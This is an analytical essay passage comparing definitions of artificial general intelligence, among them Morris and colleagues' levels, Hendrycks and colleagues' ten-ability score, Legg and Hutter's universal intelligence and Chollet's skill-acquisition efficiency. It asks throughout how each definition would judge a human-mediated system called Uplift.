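Morris and colleagues examined nine existing definitions of AGI, including the Turing test and OpenAI's charter, and proposed a grid instead of a single threshold. They wanted a definition that focuses on capabilities, measures both breadth and skill, covers mental but not physical tasks, and counts what a system could do even if it has not been deployed. The tasks should be ones that people value in real life, even if they are harder to score than ordinary benchmarks. The definition should also mark stages on the way to AGI, as the levels for self-driving cars do for automation.

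One axis of the grid is performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, which is either narrow or general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples date from September 2023.

| Performance level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
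| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

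A general system is rated by the level it at least reaches on most tasks. A model that writes short essays at the 60th percentile of skilled adults but does most other things no better than an unskilled person is still an Emerging AGI, as Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT to be in 2023. They also place other definitions of AGI on the grid. Several well-known ones, including that of Shane Legg, a coauthor of the paper, fit Competent AGI best, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional AGI. Two people who agree on a system's level can therefore still disagree about whether it is "AGI".

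Autonomy has its own scale, which describes how people and an AI system divide the work:

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Typing in a text editor |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts | Checking grammar |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when a person calls on it | Summarising documents |
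| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Training against a chess program |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, while a person gives guidance or does subtasks | Scientific discovery |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | An independent personal assistant |

More capable systems can be given more autonomy, but designers can choose to give them less, for example because they think that is safer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, confirms that autonomy is a separate dimension here and not a condition for reaching a performance level. This is the biggest difference from the charter. Uplift would probably be at autonomy level 3 or 4, depending on whether the software or the mediators led, and a system at either level can be an AGI.

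Morris and colleagues count learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help as prerequisites for generality, so they treat one kind of reliance on people as a strength. Training can't cover every situation, so a system has to pick up new skills and should recognise when a problem is beyond it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI agents, also lists knowing when to seek clarification as a prerequisite in its account of their framework.

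Uplift received a great deal of help, but that does not show it could judge when to ask. Suppose a system can answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly by itself. If it asks for help with only the 20 it would get wrong, it knows its limits. If it sends all 100 to its mediators, it might get just as many right, but it has not shown that it knows its limits. According to Uplift's builders, messages went through a mediation queue as a standard step, so Uplift did not decide to seek the help.

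Uplift does better on learning. The framework does not require a system to learn without teachers, so the mediators' lessons would count if the software could then use them to perform new tasks. Storing and retrieving remarks would not be enough.

The framework also classifies systems in which people do the work. Amazon Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace where software hands out small tasks to human workers. Although it can handle a huge variety of tasks, some of them very well, Morris and colleagues put it at level 0, as "General Non-AI". A mediated system would also belong there if its mediators did nearly all the thinking.

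This seems to conflict with the framework's rule about ignoring processes, because putting Mechanical Turk at level 0 requires knowing how it produces its answers. A defender could reply that who did the work is separate from how it was done. An examiner may not care how a candidate thinks but still care whether the candidate took the exam in person. This reply works well when people do all the work, as on Mechanical Turk, or none of it. But people did some of the work for Uplift, and the framework has no rule for where level 0 ends in such cases.

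"Levels of AGI" rates DALL-E 2, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, as Expert in principle. In practice it may be only Competent, because most users can't write descriptions that bring out its best work, and some people sell descriptions that do. A tester who reports a system's level should therefore also report who was operating it.

Critics have found other gaps in Morris and colleagues' framework. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality on five levels, whereas the framework only separates narrow from general. A five-level scale would suit Uplift, whose builders showed it giving advice on many subjects but not doing most kinds of mental work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that no fixed procedure governs how the framework's levels or tests will change. Google DeepMind itself,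 in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), calls the framework a first step.

### Which people, which tasks and which labour market

"Human level" means little unless a definition says which humans it refers to. A typical adult can't remove an appendix, so a program that only matched a typical adult at surgery would be dangerous. Morris and colleagues therefore compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English.

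Percentiles work less well for a mediated system, because they describe individuals and the mediators are a group. A fairer comparison would be with a team of the same size, given the same amount of time.

Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that tests designed for people assume the test-taker shares the basic features of human intelligence, which an AI may not. When a mediated system takes such a test, the result may accurately measure only the abilities of its human mediators.

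Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, points out that definitions also differ on whether AGI must do all tasks or most, and whether physical tasks count. Even "most" is ambiguous. If a system outperforms people in six of an economy's ten occupations, but those six earn only 35% of all wages, it does most of the jobs but not most of the valuable work. Morris and colleagues decline to set a pass mark. They accept that nobody can list every task, and propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. This would help in judging mediated systems, because mediators can't prepare the software for tasks that nobody has written yet.

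Hernández-Orallo, also writing for the OECD, argues that AI tends to move people into new tasks, such as monitoring AI systems and curating their training material. Uplift's mediators did this kind of work. If mediation becomes a common occupation, it belongs on the list of jobs, and a system that depends on human mediators can't do that job for itself. Such a system could still meet a definition that requires AGI to do most jobs, but not one that requires every job.

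People also improve as their tools do. Interconnects gives the example of professional Go players, who got better after strong Go programs appeared, and asks how AI could fully replace a job that AI keeps making easier. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people an AI is compared with may use AI tools, and suggest that it depends on the task. If they may, a test of a mediated system would compare people helped by AI with an AI helped by people, and the two might be hard to tell apart.

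A tester could keep the standard stable by fixing the list of jobs and the tools at a certain date. Nilsson's list would work, since it came from a particular database. But after twenty years, a fixed list might describe an economy that no longer exists. Updating the list would keep it relevant, but a system could then qualify as AGI one year and not the next without getting any worse.

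## Definitions that compare a system with a person's mental abilities

People are the one example of general intelligence that almost everyone accepts. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls them the "textbook example". A natural way to define AGI is therefore to list the mental abilities people have, such as reasoning, memory and hearing, and check whether a machine has them.

A list like this can reveal gaps that don't show up in a system's work. An assistant with no memory of its clients from one day to the next can still write excellent contracts if a colleague hands it the right file each morning. Human mediators often make up for such gaps, so testing each ability separately should be a good way to show what the mediators contribute.

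Two recent papers that use people as the standard disagree about whether current language models are AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57%, where 100% is AGI. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, February 2026) argued that current models already qualified as AGI. Models improved between the two papers, but most of the disagreement is about which human abilities a general intelligence needs.

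### The well-educated adult as the standard

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They compare the system with one person, not with the pooled knowledge of all educated people. Their definition leaves out physical skills and economic value, the latter because the iPhone can bring in billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

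To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of test results. The psychologists mainly used factor analysis, which looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits are usually good at repeating lists of words too, a single ability, short-term memory, may explain both results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory's three layers: general intelligence, or *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

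Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10% of the total. They left out smell, touch and movement. The table gives an example task for each ability, with the scores they published for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
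| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Find the chance that an airline has overbooked a flight | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number after two days of other experiences | 0% | 0% |
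| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Spot what is missing from a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React as soon as a signal appears | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The total is the sum of ten scores, each between 0 and 10. The definition is graded and also sets a threshold, because a system can score 57% but counts as AGI only at 100%.

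Each ability has smaller parts with their own pass marks. For instance, inferring rules from patterns is worth 4 points out of 100. Testers measure it with matrix puzzles like those in the 2019 study of the mediated system that came before Uplift. They present the puzzles once as pictures and once in words. On each version, a system gets 0 points if it does worse than the average person, 1 if it is above average, and 2 if it reaches the top tenth. Even if the mediated system had earned its very high score without help from people, that result would have been worth at most 4 points.

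A full score is much harder to reach than "well-educated adult" suggests. It requires competition-level algebra, some multivariate calculus, a good sense of rhythm and very few invented facts. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a degree. Most graduates would probably fall short, so a machine could match a typical educated adult and still not be an AGI by this measure.

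The published scores are now mainly of historical interest. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 figures in November. Anyone can grade a newer model on the published tasks, but some tasks leave room for judgement, so two graders could reach different totals.

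Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* similarly proposes its own taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match, and a way to evaluate systems on them.

### Whether human tests work on machines

CHC theory describes how mental abilities correlate in people, and they may correlate differently in machines. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, which would be a reason to give it extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it the same weight as everything else because they didn't know whether the pattern holds for AI.

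There is some evidence that language models' abilities vary together less than they used to. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports an analysis of models' results on four benchmarks. In 2023 and 2024, a single underlying dimension accounted for 92% of the variation between models, so a model that was good at one benchmark was nearly always good at the rest. The figure fell to 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. When a system's abilities vary separately, a single number describes it less well, so the ten separate scores are more informative than their sum.

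Scores on human tests can also fail to predict what a model does. The same paper cites a comparison in which ranking models by their answers to psychological questionnaires gave a different order from ranking them by their behaviour on related tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Those questionnaires measure attitudes, so the result doesn't show that the memory or mathematics tests are misleading, but it is a good reason to check whether they are.

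Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, raise a more basic problem. Nobody thinks an adult is unintelligent for failing a test on a subject they have never come across. A test score reflects both ability and exposure to the material, and the two are very hard to separate in a language model because outsiders can't see its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to reword the questions, which catches memorised answers but not broader familiarity with the type of problem. In a mediated system, the mediators' notes are another source of exposure, but an easier one to deal with because the builders can read them.

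### How a high total can hide a missing memory

Consider two systems. System A gets full marks on nine abilities and nothing for long-term memory storage. System B gets 9 out of 10 on everything:

A: 9 × 10 + 0 = 90

B: 10 × 9 = 90

Systems A and B have the same total, but they would be very different to work with. If a client says on Monday that she has changed jobs, System A will have forgotten by Wednesday and she will have to explain again in every conversation, while System B will usually remember.

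Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example. They warn that a system with 90% overall and 0% for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, but in a sum, a high score on one ability makes up for a low score on another. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would fit the comparison better. System B would still get 9 out of 10, and System A would get 0.

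That may be too harsh. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, compares the failings of language models to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory. He doesn't think people with such conditions lack general intelligence. On this view, System A is intelligent but disabled. Hendrycks and colleagues could accept that and still say System A falls short of AGI, because they ask whether a system matches a healthy, well-educated adult.

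### Supports that hide a missing ability

A system that lacks an ability may use something else to produce similar results. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and give two main examples.

A model can use a long context as a substitute for memory. The context is the text the model can take into account at once, much like a person's working memory. If a programmer pastes an entire project into it every morning, the model will seem to remember the previous day's work. This is expensive, and it stops working when a task accumulates weeks of material.

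The other is search. A model that often invents facts gives better answers when it can look things up. This hides the fact that it can't reliably recall what it learned in training and has no lasting record of its own experiences.

The tests are meant to remove these supports. To test long-term memory, testers must start a new session to clear the context and switch off external tools such as internet search. Some tests use a delay equivalent to 48 hours of experience and others a week. In one test, the tester teaches the system a made-up cipher with a name, waits, and asks for a message in that cipher.

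Human mediators can be another such support. Unlike a long context, which belongs to the system, mediators bring in knowledge from outside, as a search engine does, but they can do much more with it. A search engine can find the rules of a cipher, while a mediator can also apply them, notice a mistake and correct the message. If System A had a mediator who took notes on every client and gave them to the system before each reply, its total would rise from 90 to 100 and it would qualify as AGI, even though its software would be unchanged.

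A group of mediators can also make a system look more versatile than any one of them. If one mediator could pass only a calculus test and another only a music test, together they would pass both. The standard is a single well-educated adult because no individual has everyone's skills.

But the memory tests allow some human involvement, because someone has to teach the system the cipher. One test checks whether it remembers corrections from users, such as a new employer or a preferred way to sign off an email. A person may therefore supply the knowledge, as long as the system stores it and uses it later without help.

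This distinction is hard to apply to Uplift because mediators worked on new material before it went into memory. A tester would need to remove the mediators before teaching Uplift anything, and keep them away during the delay so they couldn't refresh its memory. If Uplift could still learn the cipher, it would have an ability that GPT-4 and GPT-5 lacked, but if it couldn't, its memory depended on people as much as its answers did.

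People could still argue about whether the system's graph database counts as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues say that retrieving facts from a database is no substitute for an integrated memory, and they suggest that one possible solution is a module that keeps adjusting a model's weights. But their tests only check what a system can recall, so a built-in database that passed them all would presumably earn the full 10 points.

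### The argument that current models already qualify

Chen and colleagues think that critics ask more of machines than of people. They begin with a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They argue that people credit one another with general intelligence after a conversation and some evidence of problem-solving, without examining anyone's brain, even though no individual knows everything or solves every problem. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines in the same way. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think that clear cases are still recognisable, since a person is generally intelligent and a pocket calculator is not.

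They reject several requirements as unfair:

- **Perfection.** Language models make things up, but people have false memories and biases and often state them confidently.
- **A body.** People would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to them only by radio. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did nothing to reduce his intelligence.
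- **Autonomy.** The Oracle of Delphi, imagined as something that answers accurately but only when asked, would still be intelligent.
- **Efficient learning.** A chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed a single year.

According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they also reject speed and profitability as criteria for AGI. Rejecting speed directly conflicts with the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, in which speed makes up a tenth of the total score.

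Chen and colleagues sort their evidence into three tiers of increasing difficulty. The lowest is about the level of the Turing test and includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any people make either. They say that the best models had already reached the first two tiers by February 2026. Johnson mentions a separate study from the same university, published in March 2025, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans.

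Several tiers of evidence are harder to dismiss than any one test, because a trick that fools a judge in conversation won't win a mathematics medal. Subasioglu and Subasioglu reply that the tiers are only as good as the tests in them. If each test measures something slightly different, passing all of them doesn't establish a single property called general intelligence. Chen and colleagues could answer that the same is true of the evidence for intelligence in people, although for people there is a long record of scores on different tests being correlated.

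### Objections about what happens inside

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that behaviour can't define intelligence. In principle, an enormous look-up table could contain a good reply to every possible message. It would pass any test taken at a keyboard without being at all intelligent, and the intelligence behind its replies would belong to the people who wrote it.

This is a good argument against *defining* intelligence by behaviour, but Chen and colleagues mostly use behaviour as evidence. Maudlin replies that we can reasonably infer intelligence from a person's answers because we know they come from a human brain, and that we should withdraw the inference if we learn that the person was reading them off a phone. Whether this reply applies to a language model is debatable, since nobody has shown that a model works like a lookup table or a phone. But it applies very well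 to a mediated system, because we already know that people contributed to the answers.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, also argue that similar behaviour can have very different causes. In one experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs that showed people from those that didn't, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. Marcus is also a coauthor of *A Definition of AGI*.

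Their most useful evidence is a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of various news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was limited or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers even when told that the matter was uncertain. Chen and colleagues can allow a machine to reach its answers differently from a person. But misplaced confidence is a fault in the behaviour itself, so it counts against the models even by their standard. How much it should count is less clear, since some people are overconfident too.

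Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that models depend on "human scaffolding", meaning that people formulate the tasks, evaluate the results and correct the mistakes. Uplift's mediators did similar work. If this objection is right, many ordinary language models in early 2026 were partly mediated systems, with their users as the mediators. But the objection applies to the technology at one stage, and it weakens as models take on longer tasks and check more of their own work.

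*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the argument to functionalism, the theory that something is a mind because of what it does, not what it is made of. Readers who reject functionalism are unlikely to accept the conclusion, even if models perform well in olympiads.

### Objections about what the definition includes

Other critics think that Chen and colleagues set the requirements too low. Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, suggests that general intelligence might require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting to reach them. He thinks the Oracle of Delphi example answers this objection too quickly. The example shows that something can be intelligent without acting on its own, but Conner asks whether it can be *generally* intelligent, and a system that only answers questions never has to decide what to do next.

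Daniel Story points out a shift in the argument of Chen and colleagues, who define general intelligence by what humans can do and then call it biased to expect a machine to do the human tasks that involve a body. The word "almost" in their definition lets them leave out some tasks, but they would need to explain why they chose these. *Turing cycles* (2026) describes a similar slip between "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence", and criticizes the question more than their answer. Elisa Freschi objects to the chess example because babies learn to speak from so little language. The question of whether to include learning efficiency arises for definitions that count the ability to learn.

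### What the two papers imply for a mediated system

Neither paper requires autonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve it for separate categories, such as "recursive AI", which would carry out all of AI research and development without human input. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticises them for not stating whether performing when prompted is enough. A mediated system therefore doesn't fail the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues just because people direct it. But it has to show the ten abilities itself, and on the natural reading of the testing rules, the mediators couldn't help it during the tests.

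Uplift would have failed even if they had stayed. If it handled only text, it would have lost 10 points each for vision and hearing, and 8 for working memory with sounds and images. If its thoughts were still waiting in the queue for people, it would also have lost the 10 points for speed and the 6 for fluency, whose tests last about a minute. Even with perfect marks on everything else, it would have scored 56 out of 100, one point below GPT-5. Skipping the queue might have won back some of the points for speed and fluency, but the software would then have had to earn the rest of its points by itself.

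Chen and colleagues set a lower bar for the software and give less weight to the mediators. By their standard, a mediated system built around one of the models they had in mind would already contain a general intelligence, whether or not anyone was correcting it. Uplift is harder to classify because it used much older language models, including GPT-3. Its best answers might have reached the expert tier, but Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from what a system does, and the people in the queue did some of Uplift's work. The fairest evidence would be the answers it gave without them, but the clearest surviving example is the pair of short labels from the Bypass, which is not enough to reach even the lowest tier.

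## Definitions that count the ability to learn

A system can be very skilled without being good at learning. Its makers may have trained it on huge amounts of data, or it may rely on people who already have the skill. Some researchers therefore define intelligence by how well a system gains new skills, and treat the skills it already has as weak evidence of intelligence.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) imagine a change in the rules of chess. Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Deep Blue played better than Kasparov, but it could not learn a new game itself and relied on its engineers for that.

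They also ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult can do far more, but the child may learn faster. They argue that solving a hard problem immediately is mostly a matter of experience, and that solving it eventually may take hardly any intelligence, since a program could just try a vast number of answers. This leaves the speed of learning as the measure of intelligence.

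If a definition of AGI counts the ability to learn, a tester of a mediated system such as Uplift should look less at the quality of its answers and more at what its software became able to do because people helped it.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, and includes a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing.

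In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a reward if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess, so doing well across many such games requires learning.

Their formula adds up the agent's results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

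- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it.

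Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should bet on the simpler pattern, and their weights give higher scores to agents that do so on average.

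Here is a toy version with three environments and invented numbers. The specialist plays chess perfectly but plays nothing else, while the learner is fairly good at simple games and poor at chess.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a heavily biased coin | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Alternating between "up" and "down" | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
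| Chess | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 0.2 |

Specialist: 1/32 ≈ 0.03

Learner: 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.28

The learner scores nine times as much. Describing chess actually takes far more than 5 bits, so chess would have a tiny weight. Legg and Hutter therefore give Deep Blue a very low score. They rank it below a crude program that only keeps statistics on which actions earned rewards, because that program can improve at almost anything.

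A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the choice of language can reverse the ranking. If chess took 2 bits in another language and the coin game took 5, the specialist would score 0.25 and the learner only 0.15. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language can lengthen a program by no more than a fixed amount, which is small for any reasonable language. But a difference of three bits was enough to reverse the ranking here, so the fixed amount would have to be very small to prevent this.

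*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, because the world need not be simple. Still, infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, so anyone who drops simplicity needs another way to weight them.

A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. At each step, it considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward over the possible futures.

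Nobody can build AIXI, because it relies on K, the length of the shortest program that describes something, and K is not computable. To find the shortest program, AIXI would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those run for a long time without producing anything, and no general method can tell whether such a program will ever finish. The exact intelligence score also depends on K, so it is not computable either. Even with the values of K, AIXI could not work through all the possible futures in practice. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a usable test is not straightforward.

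The formula sets no threshold for AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses it loosely as a scale. The report places AGI at roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, artificial superintelligence (ASI) far higher, and AIXI at the top.

They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison would be with a language model's design and training procedure, over a whole lifetime of tasks. If AIXI is compared with a finished model instead, it should first be given the same training data. By the same reasoning, Uplift should be compared with another learner that has received the same emails and notes from mediators.

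### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". AIXI has unlimited computing power, so Wang would consider it irrelevant to intelligence in this sense.

*Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains "insufficient" as three conditions combined: the system is finite, it is open to whatever comes up, and it works in real time. An emergency doctor meets all three, because she can't read all the research, she sees patients with symptoms she has never seen before, and she has to decide within minutes. For her, adaptation means using her experience with past patients to predict what will happen to a new one, and dividing her limited time sensibly among everyone waiting.

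Wang presents this as a working definition to guide research, not as a summary of how people use the word. It should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful and simple. It has to count an average person as intelligent without ruling out non-human intelligence. It should also exclude an ordinary sorting program, which does useful mental work but never adapts.

*What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) proposes a more lenient definition. It defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and general intelligence as adaptation to an open environment, where the future may not resemble the past and nobody has listed the problems in advance. A system adapts if its internal state changes and its performance tends to improve while conditions are fairly stable.

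According to Xu, a machine shows intelligence only when it works out how to solve a problem, not when people tell it how. Xu accepts the surprising consequence that a typical machine learning system is intelligent during training but not during testing. On this view, a chatbot that has finished training would be a very good product of intelligence, a bit like a textbook.

That seems too strict for current language models. A model can pick up the rules of a made-up game from a conversation and play better by the tenth round, which fits Xu's description of adaptation that lasts until the conversation ends.

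*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, as people do when they call an animal or a human expert intelligent. This seems right, because a system that constantly adapts but never gets good at anything would be a strange example of intelligence.

### Chollet's discount for data and built-in knowledge

Unlike Wang and Xu, François Chollet provides a way to calculate how much credit a system deserves for a skill. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains relative to what it started with and what it was then shown.

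Developers can give a program skill by building in the solution. For example, an engineer might study a type of IQ question, work out the method and write it into a program. Chollet argues that such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof, because the only intelligence at work is the engineer's.

They can also raise a system's skill by giving it more training data. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. But within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet points out that even a table could master any video game if it stored enough situations and always copied the action from the nearest match.

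In his formula, a system's intelligence is an average over tasks, and each task contributes:

ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E), summed over all C

- ω is the value people place on the task, and θ is the level of skill the system has to reach.
- C is a curriculum, one possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that was in the system before training.
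- E stands for experience, the relevant new information the system receives in training, relative to the size of the solution.
- GD is generalisation difficulty. It is the share of the solution still missing after someone combines the starting system with the simplest program that does perfectly in training.

Dividing by P + E lowers the score of a system that needed more built-in knowledge (P) or more data (E) to reach the same skill.

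Suppose systems A and B both learn to sort insurance claims and reach 90% on the same test, A after 10 demonstrations and B after 1,000 corrections from people. Both have a task value (ω) of 1, a skill threshold (θ) of 0.9, priors (P) of 0.2 and a single curriculum. If each of A's demonstrations supplies 6% of the solution, A's experience (E) is 0.6. With a generalization difficulty (GD) of 0.2, A scores 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.225.

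It is tempting to conclude that B is a hundred times less efficient, but Chollet counts information, not examples. B's result depends on what was in the corrections:

| System | E | GD | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 informative demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.225 |
| B: 10 informative corrections and 990 repeats of things it already knew | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.225 |
| B: 1,000 corrections, each with 1% of the solution that it had still not absorbed | 10 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
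| B: 1,000 corrections that include the answer to every test question | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

If most of the corrections only repeated what B had already learned, they don't count against B, and it scores the same as A. If B needed the repetition to learn, each repeated correction counts as experience, and B scores about a thirteenth as much as A.

In the last row, the test contains only the corrections. B could pass by looking up what people had told it, so GD and the credit are both zero, even though B still scores 90%.

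The formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly. Chollet suggests comparing systems that start with similar knowledge, on tasks that neither the systems nor their developers have seen. His own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of coloured-grid puzzles with about three demonstrations each, and he says a typical person can solve most of them without practice. (ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra's score depended so heavily on its harness, is a later test in the series.)

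Chen and colleagues reject efficiency as a requirement, and they are right if the question is who will win at chess. Chollet is asking who would do better at a game neither player has seen, and there the faster learner would probably do better. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, takes a sensible middle position, expressing doubt that everything people mean by intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning but accepting that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet himself doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one.

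### Bennett's artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also counts the ability to adapt, but objects to treating it as a property of software alone. What a program achieves depends on the hardware that runs it and on the environment that determines whether it has succeeded. A developer who builds an AI for some purpose and then judges the result is part of that environment, so the same program can succeed or fail depending on who judges it.

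Bennett thinks this mistake affects both Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's. Both rely on Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on the machine that interprets the program. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, a suitable choice of machine can make any software agent score as optimal, which is an extreme version of the problem in the toy example.

Bennett offers an alternative in which system A is more adaptable than system B if it can complete every task that B can and some others as well. Adapting quickly and with little energy also counts toward adaptability. Bennett defines an AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist and can set priorities, plan, and carry out useful experiments. This requires autonomy, motives of its own, a grasp of cause and effect, and the ability to judge when to explore and when to use what it already knows.

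A scientist is a good standard because research keeps producing problems with no existing answer to copy. It is also a demanding standard, since most people aren't scientists, and a machine that could learn any ordinary job as quickly as a person would still fail it if it couldn't design an experiment.

Bennett also argues that efficient learning matters even when the final skill is the same. Suppose two people watch the same three table repairs, and afterwards both can fix tables perfectly. According to Bennett, the more efficient learner must have learned more from those repairs, and will be able to fix something the other can't, such as a chair. A test that only includes tables would not reveal this difference.

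### Teachers who speed up learning and helpers who supply answers

None of these definitions rules out teachers. Chollet explicitly includes teaching in a system's curriculum, and he says a better curriculum will bring out more of the system's intelligence. Legg and Hutter compare their reward signal to the treats people use to train animals. A system could therefore rely on continual human mediation and still do well under these definitions, provided the software learns from it.

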